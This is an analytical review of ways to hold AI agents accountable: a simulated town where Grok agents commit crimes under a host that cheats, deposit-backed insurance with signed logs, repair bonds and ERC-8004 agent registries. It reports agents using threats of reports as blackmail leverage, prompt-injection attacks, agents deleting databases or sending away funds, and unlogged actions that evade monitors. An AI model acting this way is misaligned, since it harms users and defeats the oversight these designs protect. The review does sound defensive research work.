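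Requiring proof wouldn't stop agents from choosing their targets for selfish reasons. A bad agent could collect proofs against its closest rivals and ignore everyone else's violations, or use a proof for blackmail. Some of the bad agents in the fishing simulation threatened to report competitors as leverage, and such a threat would be much harder to ignore if it were backed by two contradictory signed statements.

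## CoordX World: a shared record tested against a dishonest host

Ye and Steinhardt's platform made mistakes but applied its own rules honestly, which a platform owned by one of the competitors might not do. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood and colleagues, 30 November 2026) reports four studies of a simulated town called CoordX World. In the fourth study, the platform's host let its own agents break the rules and convicted other organisations' agents of things they had not done.

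The researchers pre-registered each study by writing down their hypotheses and methods before the first main run. They published all 79 main runs.

### A town of ten Grok agents

CoordX World imitates a town that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergence World*. They ran the town for 15 days with several language models. Claude agents committed no crimes. Grok agents committed 183 and died out within four days, according to Fortune (2026). Agents could report crimes, but the reports had no effect.

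The original software isn't public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published prompts, rules and logs. They used only Grok agents because they wanted the hardest case.

Each run has ten agents and lasts two or three days of 24 game hours. Every hour, each living agent takes a turn and can use tools to move, talk, vote, work and so on. Four of the 39 tools count as crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and burning down a building. Agents earn credits by working and spend them to restore their energy, which falls from 100 to zero in six hours. An agent that stays at zero for ten hours dies.

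### Refusing an action before it happens

CoordX is a system for keeping a shared record without a central server. When the town uses it, every tool call is a signed entry attached to an earlier one. The signature proves which agent made the call, but not whether the rules allow it.

A separate document, called a type, contains the rules. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains that each party applies these rules to its own copy of the record. A rule can read the new entry, the entries it descends from and any entries it cites. It can't read a clock or anything outside the record, and it always finishes, so parties with the same entries reach the same verdict. The record identifies the type by its hash, so nobody can quietly change the rules later.

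A party admits an entry that follows the rules and refuses one that breaks them. If the party hasn't yet received something it needs for the check, the entry waits. In the strict version of the town, the type refuses every call to a crime tool, and the simulation carries out only admitted calls, so an agent's attempt to punch its neighbour has no effect.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this prevention, as opposed to deterrence, which punishes an offender afterwards. Older research on software agents uses the term "regimentation" for prevention. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation leaves no room for emergencies, such as when a driver has good reason to speed.

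A type can't, for example, prevent the double sale of item 7. Suppose an entry in the record shows that S owns the item, and S attaches two sales to that entry, one to A and one to B. Neither sale is part of the other's past, so checking one against the rules can't take the other into account, and the parties admit both. The type can then be used to prove that S sold the item twice, but only after the fact. Banning punches is easier because the forbidden call is visible in the entry itself.

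### Signing, preventing and punishing

Study 1 ran each version of the town three times. Agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run with no enforcement, and 8.7 when they signed every call but no type checked it. This difference means little because the unenforced runs ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. Nobody used the signatures for anything, so there was no reason to expect them to change behaviour.

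With the strict type, agents committed no crimes, and CoordX rejected 87 attempts. Other versions of the type allowed a limited number of each crime, and no run exceeded its limits. In one of these runs, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching. A ban therefore has to cover every harmful action, not just the most common one.

Preventing crime didn't always keep the agents alive. One of the three strict runs ended with only three agents alive because the others had run out of energy. Agents often failed to recharge even when they had credits, so the researchers added automatic recharging for the later studies. They also made crime more rewarding by giving agents 80 points of Influence, which raised their wages, for punching or intimidating someone.

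Study 2 compared four versions over five runs each. The prevention version again had no crimes and was the only one in which every run met the researchers' test of stability. The two versions that punished offenders had 267 and 260 crimes, compared with 191 without any enforcement. But victims could report a crime only at the police station, and few went there. Agents filed 54 reports in those two versions combined.

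In Study 3, agents could report from anywhere. Proof came from witnesses in one version and from the signed record in the other. The table shows totals over five two-day runs of each version. Anchor is the agent that committed most of the crimes.

| | Witnesses | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
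| Proven reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Crimes against reporters | 15 | 17 |

The gap between 42% and 92% mostly reflects how the researchers set the software to accept reports. When a report relied on witnesses, the software didn't weigh their testimony. It accepted each genuine report with a fixed probability taken from police statistics for New South Wales (48.6% for intimidation, 30% for punching, 21.1% for theft and 6.5% for arson). With the signed record, it accepted every report that matched a crime, and the three failed reports matched none. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave as the certainty of proof varies, but it doesn't measure how much better a signed record is than a witness.

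### Why crime still paid

Hyland-Wood and colleagues did a rough calculation for intimidation. An agent gained 80 by intimidating somebody and lost 210 if a report was proven. Other agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalties were

signed record: 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69

witnesses: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34.

Both are below 80, so intimidation brought an average profit of about 11 even when proof was certain, and 46 when proof depended on witnesses.

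When proof is certain, intimidation is no longer profitable once agents report more than 80/210, or 38%, of cases. If proof depends on witnesses, they would have to report 78%. The signed record therefore came close to making crime unprofitable, and a slightly higher penalty of 243 would have been enough at the existing reporting rate. But victims still had to file reports, and they often didn't, as in Ng and Shen's marketplace court.

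### Did sanctions change behaviour?

Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in Study 3 and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, so the agent typically offended again on its next turn. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend.

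Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter Anchor, the agent that received them. This is unsurprising given its prompt. The profile published by Akkil and colleagues instructs Anchor to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggests "physical confrontations" as a method. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. In Study 2 it committed about 250 crimes in each version with punishment and 152 in the version without.

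Anchor's behaviour is still weak evidence that sanctions don't work on language-model agents in general. Crime brought a net gain on average, so even a perfectly calculating agent would have continued. Reports also tend to come soon after crimes, when an agent in the middle of a series of attacks may attack again whether or not anyone punishes it.

The version with witnesses offers a better test, because whether a genuine report led to a sanction depended on chance. Researchers could compare what Anchor did after successful and failed reports of the same kind of crime, and any consistent difference would be due to the sanction.

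The researchers attribute the lower crime total under the signed record to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, which accounts for 19 of the total drop of 36. Either change could be due to chance, since the five runs with the signed record each had between 5 and 43 crimes.

The agents may also have responded to being told that proof was certain, rather than to the proof itself. In the signed-record version, they read in their prompt that "a reported crime is always proven". In the witness version, they read only that a crime might be. In Study 2, the signed-record version had fewer proven reports than the witness version (11 against 17), yet agents other than Anchor committed half as many crimes (9 against 18). These numbers are small, but they hint that the agents responded more to the wording of the prompt than to the proof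 they had experienced.

Such wording can have large effects. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to choose a supplier under an environmental rule that nearly doubled the price. No one audited or fined the models. When the prompt stated the rule without mentioning a penalty, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed it 60% of the time. Adding that a fine was possible but unlikely reduced this to 8%. When the prompt also said that another company had been fined, compliance rose to 92%.

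Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest combining the signed record with the less certain wording. If crime stayed low, the proof itself would probably be the reason.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) examines punishment in a simpler setting, a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. Among the 11 models compared, contributions fell furthest for those that spent the most on punishment. This doesn't show that punishment caused the fall, but it gives little reason to assume that punishment works on these models as it does on people.

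### Attacks on reporters

In Study 3, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, compared with 61 in Study 2. These may be retaliation, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret them, but an agent that attacks everyone will also hit some of its accusers. The 32 crimes were 12% of the total in Study 3. Random attacks would have hit a reporter 11% of the time if, on average, one of Anchor's nine possible victims had reported it.

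A fairer test would compare the number of attacks on an agent before and after it filed a report. In a different game, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave out in the next.

Reporting can be dangerous even if the attacks aren't revenge. Hiding the reporter's name, as an escrow does, would help a witness more than a victim, because the offender can easily guess that the victim reported. Prevention avoids this danger because it doesn't depend on reports.

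### Three organisations and one cheat

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report, and the researchers concede that an ordinary central log would have worked just as well. In Study 4, they divided the agents among three organisations. A and B had three agents each, and C had four, including Anchor. All versions of the town combined prevention with punishment.

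In the central version, C hosted the platform. It checked every call, kept the only log and judged all reports. In the shared version, each organisation ran its own node, which checked signed entries against the strict type. Two rules applied:

- An action took effect only if the nodes of all organisations except the author's admitted it.
- A report succeeded only if the signed entry for the crime existed and the nodes of all organisations except the accused's had admitted it.

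The researchers ran each version five times with an honest C and five times with a dishonest one. The cheating was scripted, so it didn't depend on what the language model decided to do:

1. C let its own agents use the crime tools.
2. C deleted their crimes from its log.
3. Every four hours, from hour 4 to hour 44, one of C's agents falsely accused an agent from A or B of intimidation. This produced 11 false reports per run, or 55 in total.

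| | Crimes | Refused attempts | Innocent agents' convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, C honest | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Central, C cheats | 71 | 6 | 55 |
| Shared, C honest | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Shared, C cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes under the cheating host, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints, including 15 from C's own agents, and the host rejected every one. In the shared version, C's node approved 79 forbidden calls by its own agents, but A's and B's nodes refused them all.

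The researchers expected agents to stop complaining once they saw that complaints achieved nothing, or to strike back at C's agents, but they did neither. Agents from A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. Nobody proposed removing any of C's agents, although the town's rules allowed it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that current agents can't be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. But every agent's prompt included the statement that "a reported crime is proven from the record", which was false under the cheating host. The agents may have trusted this statement over their own experience, and they had only two days to learn otherwise.

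### How much followed from the design

The crime and conviction counts in Study 4 mostly show that the software worked as intended. A host programmed to accept every false report accepted all 55. The researchers say they expected these results by design and would have considered the test invalid without them. Their two actual predictions were about how the agents would react, and both failed.

The number of crimes also depended on which organisation had Anchor. A single random draw put it in C for every run. If Anchor had belonged to A, the same dishonest host would have blocked its attempts. There might then have been few crimes or none, but the 55 false convictions would have remained.

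The shared version produced no false convictions, but that doesn't show whether it could convict a guilty agent. A report succeeds only if the other organisations' nodes admitted the crime to the shared record. An honest node never does this, so nobody can be convicted as long as one of those nodes is honest. This makes the design accurate, but Study 4 didn't test whether it is complete.

The comparison also left out an obvious middle course, in which C still hosted the platform but every agent signed its calls and the other organisations kept copies of the log, much as monitors do for web certificates. C's central platform didn't use signed entries. If it had, a judge who required the accused's signature would have rejected all 55 false reports, because C couldn't have forged one. Preventing Anchor's crimes would still have required somebody other than C to check its calls. Study 4 therefore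 supports independent checks, but it doesn't show that only a fully shared record can provide them.

Even the shared version relied on one honest program, which simulated the town and carried out only the actions the nodes had admitted. No such program controls what real organisations do. Some of their actions can still be blocked, as when a bank refuses to execute an invalid payment order, but a shared record can't stop a company from driving off with the goods in its own truck.

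Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol, and all three designed its type system. Pre-registration and open data make it harder for them to report only favourable results, but they still chose which alternatives to compare. The agents could not attack the protocol itself, and the researchers have not yet published their security analysis.

### Two colluding organisations

The script had only one cheat, but the admission rules show what would happen with two. If B secretly joined C and one of C's agents tried to punch somebody, the call would still need A's approval, so A could block it alone. However many organisations there are, a single honest one is enough to stop all the others from taking forbidden actions.

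Convicting an innocent agent from A would be easier, because A's node has no say when one of its own agents is accused. If the judge relies on what the other nodes report, B and C can convict anyone they like by both claiming to have found a crime. A judge who asks to see the signed entry would catch this lie.

B and C could still set a trap. When an agent from A tries to use a crime tool, honest nodes refuse the call and no harm is done. B and C could instead deliberately admit the call, let the crime happen and then report it. The evidence would be genuine, since A's agent did sign the forbidden call. Meanwhile, B and C could work with A to block every such call by each other's agents.

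### One organisation that refuses everything

A single organisation can do more damage by refusing valid calls. Suppose C's node rejects every call from A's and B's agents. Those agents can't move, work or speak, because every call needs C's approval. They also can't vote to remove C's agents, because votes are calls too.

They also can't recharge. An agent with no credits would reach zero energy after six hours and die at hour 16. The automatic recharge would keep agents with credits alive longer. If agents started with three credits, as in the original town, and each recharge filled their energy completely, they would reach zero energy at hour 24 and die at hour 34. All six agents from A and B would be dead well before the end of the 48-hour run, and no crime would be on record.

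A and B could refuse C's calls in return, but then C's agents would starve as well. A technical fault at C would have the same effect as a deliberate refusal.

Anyone with the type and the relevant entries can repeat the check, so if C signs its verdicts, its refusal of a valid call proves that C's node broke the rules. But C could avoid leaving this proof by claiming that an earlier entry hasn't arrived, or by not answering, which is the same problem as the missing receipt.

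The organisations could require fewer approvals. The table shows the trade-off, counting the author among the dishonest organisations needed for a forbidden action.

| Organisations | Approvals needed from the others | Can one refuser block valid actions? | Dishonest organisations needed for a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 2 | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | No | 2 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | Yes | 4 |
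| 4 | 2 of 3 | No | 3 |

With three organisations, removing C's veto lets a cheat succeed with only one accomplice. With four, the rule can tolerate one refuser and still stop a cheat with one accomplice. Other shared records also tolerate only a limited number of dishonest participants. The copies in *Cambium* (2026), for example, agree with high probability as long as fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest, which in a group of three means that all must be honest.

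If C keeps refusing, A and B can start a new record without C, which can't take away their copies of the old one. But they would first have to agree that C was acting in bad faith and not just offline. Their trading partners would also have to accept the new record, while C could keep presenting the old one as real.

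## Verifiable agent insurance: deposits that pay users when an agent breaks a promise

The organisations in CoordX World could each run a node and check one another's agents, but someone who rents an email assistant usually can't. The operator runs the agent, keeps its log and decides whether to pay for its mistakes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. When a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database that year, Replit's chief executive offered a refund only out of goodwill. Ordinary insurance doesn't yet fill the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the risk from AI agents as largely unpriced in existing policies, while exclusions are growing.

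*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes that operators deposit money in advance and lose part of it to the user whenever their agent breaks a specific promise. The operator guarantees its own agent with its own money, so despite the name, the design has no insurer and doesn't pool risk. Ethereum validators also put up their own money, but in this design the victim receives the fine.

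### From promise to payout

Suppose an email assistant's operator promises that the assistant will write only to addresses on an approved list. A claim then goes through six steps:

1. The operator registers the promise with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The promise consists of a rule that a computer can check, its settings (here, the approved list), a payout of 0.1 ETH and a reserve of 1 ETH. The contract stores hashes of the rule and the list, so the operator can't quietly add an address later.
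2. When a user starts a session, the operator registers the user's payment address and a public key for that session.
3. The agent's harness, the software that connects the language model to its tools, logs every tool call, including each email's recipient. After each entry, it sends the user a signed checkpoint with the number of entries so far and a hash that covers them all. It also posts hashes to the blockchain, by default after ten entries or 30 seconds, and a final one when the session ends.
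4. The user notices an email to a stranger and files a claim, with a bond and the newest checkpoint. The contract sets aside 0.1 ETH from the reserve.
5. The operator has three days to send the log and the list to an independent verifier, which compares them with all the hashes and runs the rule on the log.
6. If the agent broke the rule, the contract pays the user 0.1 ETH and returns the bond. Otherwise the 0.1 ETH goes back to the reserve and the operator keeps the bond.

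A user can win only one claim per promise in each session. When the reserve is empty, new claims wait in the order they were filed until somebody adds money. If the verifier hasn't ruled after ten days, the user can take back the bond and file again.

### Why a missing log counts against the operator

The operator keeps the log, which may contain evidence against it, so it could be tempted to lose the log deliberately. The contract removes this temptation by paying the user if the log doesn't arrive within three days or doesn't match the hashes.

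The signed checkpoints serve the same purpose as PeerReview's authenticators. If the harness signed only after each action, the operator could send an email and then never sign the entry. The harness therefore also signs each call beforehand, and runs it only once the user's software has stored the signature.

Hua and colleagues tested the system with 16 claims on Base, a network that processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. The verifier rejected all six claims about permitted actions and upheld all eight about forbidden actions or altered evidence. In the last two, the operator deleted a forbidden action from the log before posting any hash of it. The user lost the claim without a signed checkpoint but won it with one. The protection therefore depends on users having software that saves the checkpoints.

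In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) instead calls a case undecidable if an email needed permission and the permission log for that hour is lost, because the permission may have existed. Zhao leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

The stricter rule is reasonable for payouts because the operator chose to offer the promise and can keep backups, while the user can do nothing about a lost log. But under this rule, a payout doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved. A server crash can cost the operator as much as a leaked email, so anyone who judges agents by their payouts would have to tell the two apart.

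### What the bond deters

Without a bond, users could file baseless claims and hope that the operator missed the deadline. Let p be the payout, b the bond and q the chance that a claim succeeds. Filing is profitable if

q × p > (1 − q) × b, or q > b/(p + b).

With a payout of 0.1 ETH and an equal bond, as in the test claims, a user needs a better than even chance of winning for a claim to be worth filing. A bond of 0.01 ETH lowers that threshold to 9%. Hua and colleagues require only that the bond be above zero. A large bond also discourages honest users who are unsure what the log contains, although losing a bond is milder than expulsion, the penalty in Ye and Steinhardt's Backfire mechanism.

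The bond doesn't deter users who trick an agent into a real violation, because they can wait until they succeed before filing a claim. Hua and colleagues accept such claims because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever a user tells it. This policy gives operators a good reason to fix the weakness before a stranger exploits it, but it also means paying people who suffered no harm. Ten successful tricks in ten sessions would empty the 1 ETH reserve before a real victim could claim.

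An operator can also drain its own reserve. If it knows a reliable way to make its agent break the promise, it can file ten claims from its own sessions and move the whole reserve back to its wallet for a few cents in claim fees. The contract funds claims in order, so the operator can't get ahead of a user who has already filed. Users can check the reserve before each session, but the operator can still drain it between the check and the claim.

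Hua and colleagues call this a one-shot attack because the operator loses its reputation once everyone sees the empty reserve. That threat would do little to deter an operator with little reputation. The contract could instead set aside the payout when a session starts. But users have up to 30 days after a session to file a claim, so each payout would stay locked that long, and a 1 ETH reserve would cover only ten sessions a month.

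### How many violations the rules catch

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on three benchmarks. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions, such as to send money to an attacker, in the material an agent reads. In τ³-bench, agents handle airline and retail customers, and in ClawsBench they do office work. The researchers first used the logs each benchmark already produced. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, they then changed the software to record more information in a fixed format.

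| Benchmark | Model | Runs with violations | Caught, original logs | Caught, improved logs | False alarms, improved logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | not changed | 7 of 97 |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | not changed | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 |
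| ClawsBench | GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 5 of 51 |
| **All** | | **709** | **63.6%** | **79.8%** | **22 of 298 (7.4%)** |

With the original logs, there were 20 false alarms (6.7%).

The overall detection rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 60% of the runs with violations. The rules caught 18% of the remaining runs with the original logs and 59% with the improved ones. The AgentDojo test was also easier than real use because one of its rules forbade messages containing the exact phishing link used in an attack, which an operator would rarely know in advance.

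The gain on τ³-bench came mostly from recording consent. A customer might agree to a change by typing "yes, go ahead", which a simple rule can't interpret. An added tool asks the customer to approve one exact change and logs the answer. Catching many of the remaining missed violations would require a computer to understand language. In 81 runs, for example, it would have to check whether the information the agent gave the customer came from the customer or from the agent's tools.

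The true number of violations is uncertain. AgentDojo checks automatically whether an attack succeeded, but three language models labelled each τ³-bench and ClawsBench run by majority vote. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each of these two benchmarks and settled their disagreements. Their labels matched the models' in 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. The models had found only one of the five violations that people found in the ClawsBench sample, so the ClawsBench figures are weak evidence about detection.

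The system has low overhead. Logging with signed checkpoints adds less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, and recording a session on the blockchain costs under one cent. The verifier checks a log of 10,000 entries in about a third of a second.

### What a 7% false-alarm rate costs

In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gives her address. The rule reports a violation because her address isn't on the approved list. Similar gaps between what users wrote and the information available to the rules caused 15 of the 22 false alarms. The other seven came from ambiguous policies. For instance, a rule meant to stop agents from looping also flagged an agent that reread a document while editing it.

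A false-alarm rate of 7.4% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common violations are. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 sessions and the agent breaks its promise in 1% of them. The rule catches 79.8% of the ten violations, or about eight. It also raises false alarms in 7.4% of the 990 clean sessions, or about 73. Only about one alarm in ten is correct. If v is the share of sessions with a violation, the share of correct alarms is

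0.798v / (0.798v + 0.074(1 − v)).

| Sessions with a violation, out of 1,000 | Violations caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 559 | 22 | 96% |
| 100 | 80 | 67 | 55% |
| 10 | 8 | 73 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 74 | 1% |

The first row is close to the benchmarks, where 70% of runs contained violations. A paid product should be much nearer the bottom of the table.

If every alarm in the 1% case led to a payout, the operator would owe 8.1 ETH, eight times its reserve, including 7.3 ETH to users whose agent had kept its promise. The contract pays only users who file, and most people whose session went well won't file. But a user can file after every session, which, by the bond formula, is profitable on average unless the bond is at least 8% of the payout.

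A user who understands the rule can ask the assistant to email a friend who isn't on the list, then claim 0.1 ETH when it obeys. The contract can't distinguish this from a real breach because the log contains a forbidden recipient in both cases. An operator could avoid the problem by making the assistant refuse such requests, or by letting users add addresses through a form that the harness records.

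Automatic payouts work best for rules with few exceptions, such as a cap on each payment. For rules that produce many false alarms, a person should review the claim before the contract pays.

### Objective and subjective rules

Hua and colleagues call a rule objective if a computer can check it from the log. "Never send money to account 183509" is objective, while "never send money to people I don't like" is subjective. They built objective rules for five purposes: requiring permission for destructive actions, keeping an agent within its assigned scope, limiting payments, restricting recipients, and limiting how often or how much an agent acts.

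The same rule can be objective for one agent and subjective for another. "Don't delete anything without permission" is easy to check if the harness records each approval with the exact action it covers. If permission exists only in a conversation, someone has to interpret what was said.

The researchers also considered how their rules would have applied to nine real incidents. In one, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million crypto tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A cap on payments would have caught this without anyone deciding why the agent did it.

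In another incident, an agent ran a faulty shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and erased a user's home directory. A rule could have required approval of the exact command, but checking that rule would not have shown which files the command would delete. None of the rules covers an agent that allegedly published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The log could contain the whole article, but the rules provide no way to determine whether it was defamatory.

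### Making the log complete

A checkpoint protects only entries that the harness made. Hua and colleagues assume that the operator installs the logging software correctly on every path an agent can use. A dishonest operator could leave one path unlogged, send the forbidden email through it, and still present a log with valid signatures and hashes.

Zhao gives an example in which the agent's log lists three emails, but the mail gateway that all outgoing messages pass through recorded four. The log's signatures and hash links are all valid because they can't show that an entry was never written. Zhao also shows that breaches are easier to prove than compliance. One authenticated email to a forbidden address proves a breach, but proving compliance requires evidence that would have captured every email, such as a gateway log outside the agent's control.

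Few agents have such a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in use and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. In one experiment Zhao cites, hash links in the harness's own log exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a separate log exposed all 28.

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) try to make unlogged actions impossible by controlling the passwords and keys needed to act. The language model can only propose an action. A gateway decides whether to allow it, and a separate component, the Effector, carries it out. For the email assistant, only the Effector would have the mail server password. Before sending a message, the Effector would have to log the action and wait for a signed acknowledgement from a recorder.

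If nothing else has the password and the recorder is honest, every email must have an earlier log entry. In a prototype, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. A leaked password breaks the guarantee, and an operator that controls the mail account can create a second password. Users would need someone other than the operator to hold the account or run the recorder.

Alternatively, the service that receives the agent's request could keep the record. Under the scheme in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the mail service would sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and post it to a public log. The operator couldn't forge or delete these receipts. A service could still collude with the operator, and Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

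### Replacing the verifier

The verifier also has considerable power, since it could approve an accomplice's false claims or reject valid ones to please the operator. Outsiders can see the payout, the verdict and the hashes, but they can't repeat the check because the log stays private, as it may contain users' emails. Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, had already warned that agents do too many different kinds of work for one method of verification to cover them all, and that trying to build one tends to centralise power.

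A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the verifier. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes how to turn a rule into an equation whose result is zero if an action complies and positive if it doesn't. Suppose the approved addresses have the numbers 3 and 7. An email to address x then gets the score

(x − 3)² × (x − 7)².

The score is zero only if x is 3 or 7. A session's total is the sum of its scores. Emails to addresses 3, 7 and 3 give a total of zero. A fourth email to address 5 adds (5 − 3)² × (5 − 7)² = 16, so the total is no longer zero. The operator would have three days to publish a short proof that the total is zero and that the addresses come from the log it committed to, without revealing the addresses. If it couldn't, it would lose the claim.

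Gabbay's proposal has no performance tests yet, but *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) measured a similar check. Proving that a hidden number of up to 32 bits was below a limit took 6.2 milliseconds, and checking the proof took 1.0 millisecond. This would be fast enough for payment caps. Proving that a language model with 13 billion parameters computed its answer correctly takes about 15 minutes, and the proof wouldn't show that the answer was a sound judgement.

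Such proofs also can't correct a bad rule or a false log. If the operator records a $900 payment as $90, it can still prove that the recorded amount is under $100. The system therefore still depends on someone recording payments honestly, even if a proof removes the need to trust whoever checks the log.

### Paying for repair

A fixed payout has little connection to the harm. The email assistant's user gets 0.1 ETH whether the stranger received a lunch invitation or a trade secret. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a design closer to ordinary insurance, in which an underwriter conducts a review beforehand and claims cover the loss up to a limit.

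*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also ties payment to the loss, but its system, Recourse, tries to repair the damage first. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete records from one part of a database. Before the agent starts, its operator registers a way to restore the records from a backup, a formula for any remaining loss, a payout cap of $1,000 and a bond of $10,000. If the agent deletes more than it is allowed to, the system restores the backup. The formula then calculates compensation from the number of records still missing and the length of the outage.

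Recourse verifies claims in different ways, depending on the evidence and the rule. If the database company has signed the evidence, or anyone can reproduce it from public data, the claimant posts a bond and receives the money unless somebody challenges the claim in time. A challenger also posts a bond, and whoever is wrong loses theirs. With equal bonds, a challenger can expect to profit only if they are more than 50% sure that the claim is false. If the evidence comes from the operator's own software or the rule requires judgement, the claim goes to arbitration.

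In a simulation with artificial faults, Recourse left 49.8% less uncompensated harm than local repair alone. Compensation accounts for less than half of this reduction. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payments covered 1,198 units of the difference, and the other 1,332 were avoided because Recourse allowed fewer harmful actions. An ordinary escrow service with the same rules did equally well, so the blockchain added no financial protection in the simulation. The blockchain would matter if the escrow company refused to pay or disappeared.

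The system is vulnerable when nobody checks claims. When claims were inflated and nobody challenged them, the simulated loss rose from 3,782 units to 18,853. The bond can also run out if many actions fail together. A bond of ten times the payout cap covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling a claim on Base would cost $278, more than a quarter of the payout cap. However, they assume fees thousands of times higher than Hua and colleagues paid there. At the lower fees, settling a claim would cost a few cents.

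Recourse requires operators to build a repair procedure for each kind of action, while Hua and colleagues' software can log any tool that goes through the harness. But Recourse can restore a customer's database, which may be worth far more to the customer than a fixed payment. It offers nothing to the email assistant's user, because it excludes leaked data. Nobody can retrieve what a stranger has read or reliably put a limit on the harm in advance.

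## Registers of AI agents: who bears the penalty

An operator that has put up a deposit loses money when its agent breaks a promise, whether or not the agent notices. Many agents have no deposit behind them. When one of them cheats, its victims can only add a complaint to its public record and hope that someone is penalized as a result.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard for keeping registers of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The first draft appeared in August 2025, and the first registers opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The registers serve agents from different organisations that have never dealt with one another.

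### One agent, three registers

When the operator of the seller's agent S signs it up, the identity register gives S a number and a link to a file describing its services and how to reach them. The number is a token that its owner can sell like any other blockchain asset.

The reputation register collects feedback. After buying a part from S, buyer A can post a numerical rating, with up to two labels such as "quality" or "uptime" and a link to a longer document. Anyone can rate S except its registered owner and operators. A can later mark the rating as withdrawn, but this does not delete it. Anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that S paid a refund.

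The validation register holds independent checks. A validator might repeat a computation that an agent sold to a customer and record whether the result was right. A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard has the agent's owner choose the validator and leaves rewards and penalties for validators to other systems. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working validation register on the three networks they studied up to 13 May 2026, so agents there could rely only on feedback.

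Now S sells item 7 to both A and B. A gives S a rating of 0 and links to the two signed receipts. Anyone who opens the link can confirm the violation, but the register doesn't check the receipts, and S keeps its number. A program that requests S's score gets the average of the ratings it selects, and the proven violation counts as a single 0. S's operator could bring the average back up to 99 by opening new accounts and posting 99 ratings of 100, which would cost about 27 cents on the Base network.

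Under the later draft, S was to authorise each reviewer when it accepted a job. This rule stopped strangers from smearing S, but it also let S refuse authorisation to a customer it planned to cheat. The version now in use drops the rule, so honest victims can always complain, but people who never bought anything can too.

### Two million registrations, few reviewers

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 networks on 3 August 2026. In October, the dashboard of the commercial data firm ASPERN showed 941,317. By early December, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* showed 2,361,344, though part of that increase may come from wider coverage.

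Many registrations have no working agent behind them. In May, Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. The registered owner also may not run the agent. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses.

Only a tenth of the agents in ASPERN's December count had any rating, and 92% of those had exactly one reviewer. Ten addresses had written 34% of all 912,753 ratings. Some ratings read like advertisements. For example, Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a score of 96 for agent 22721, with a comment calling it "the first ERC8004 agent of its kind".

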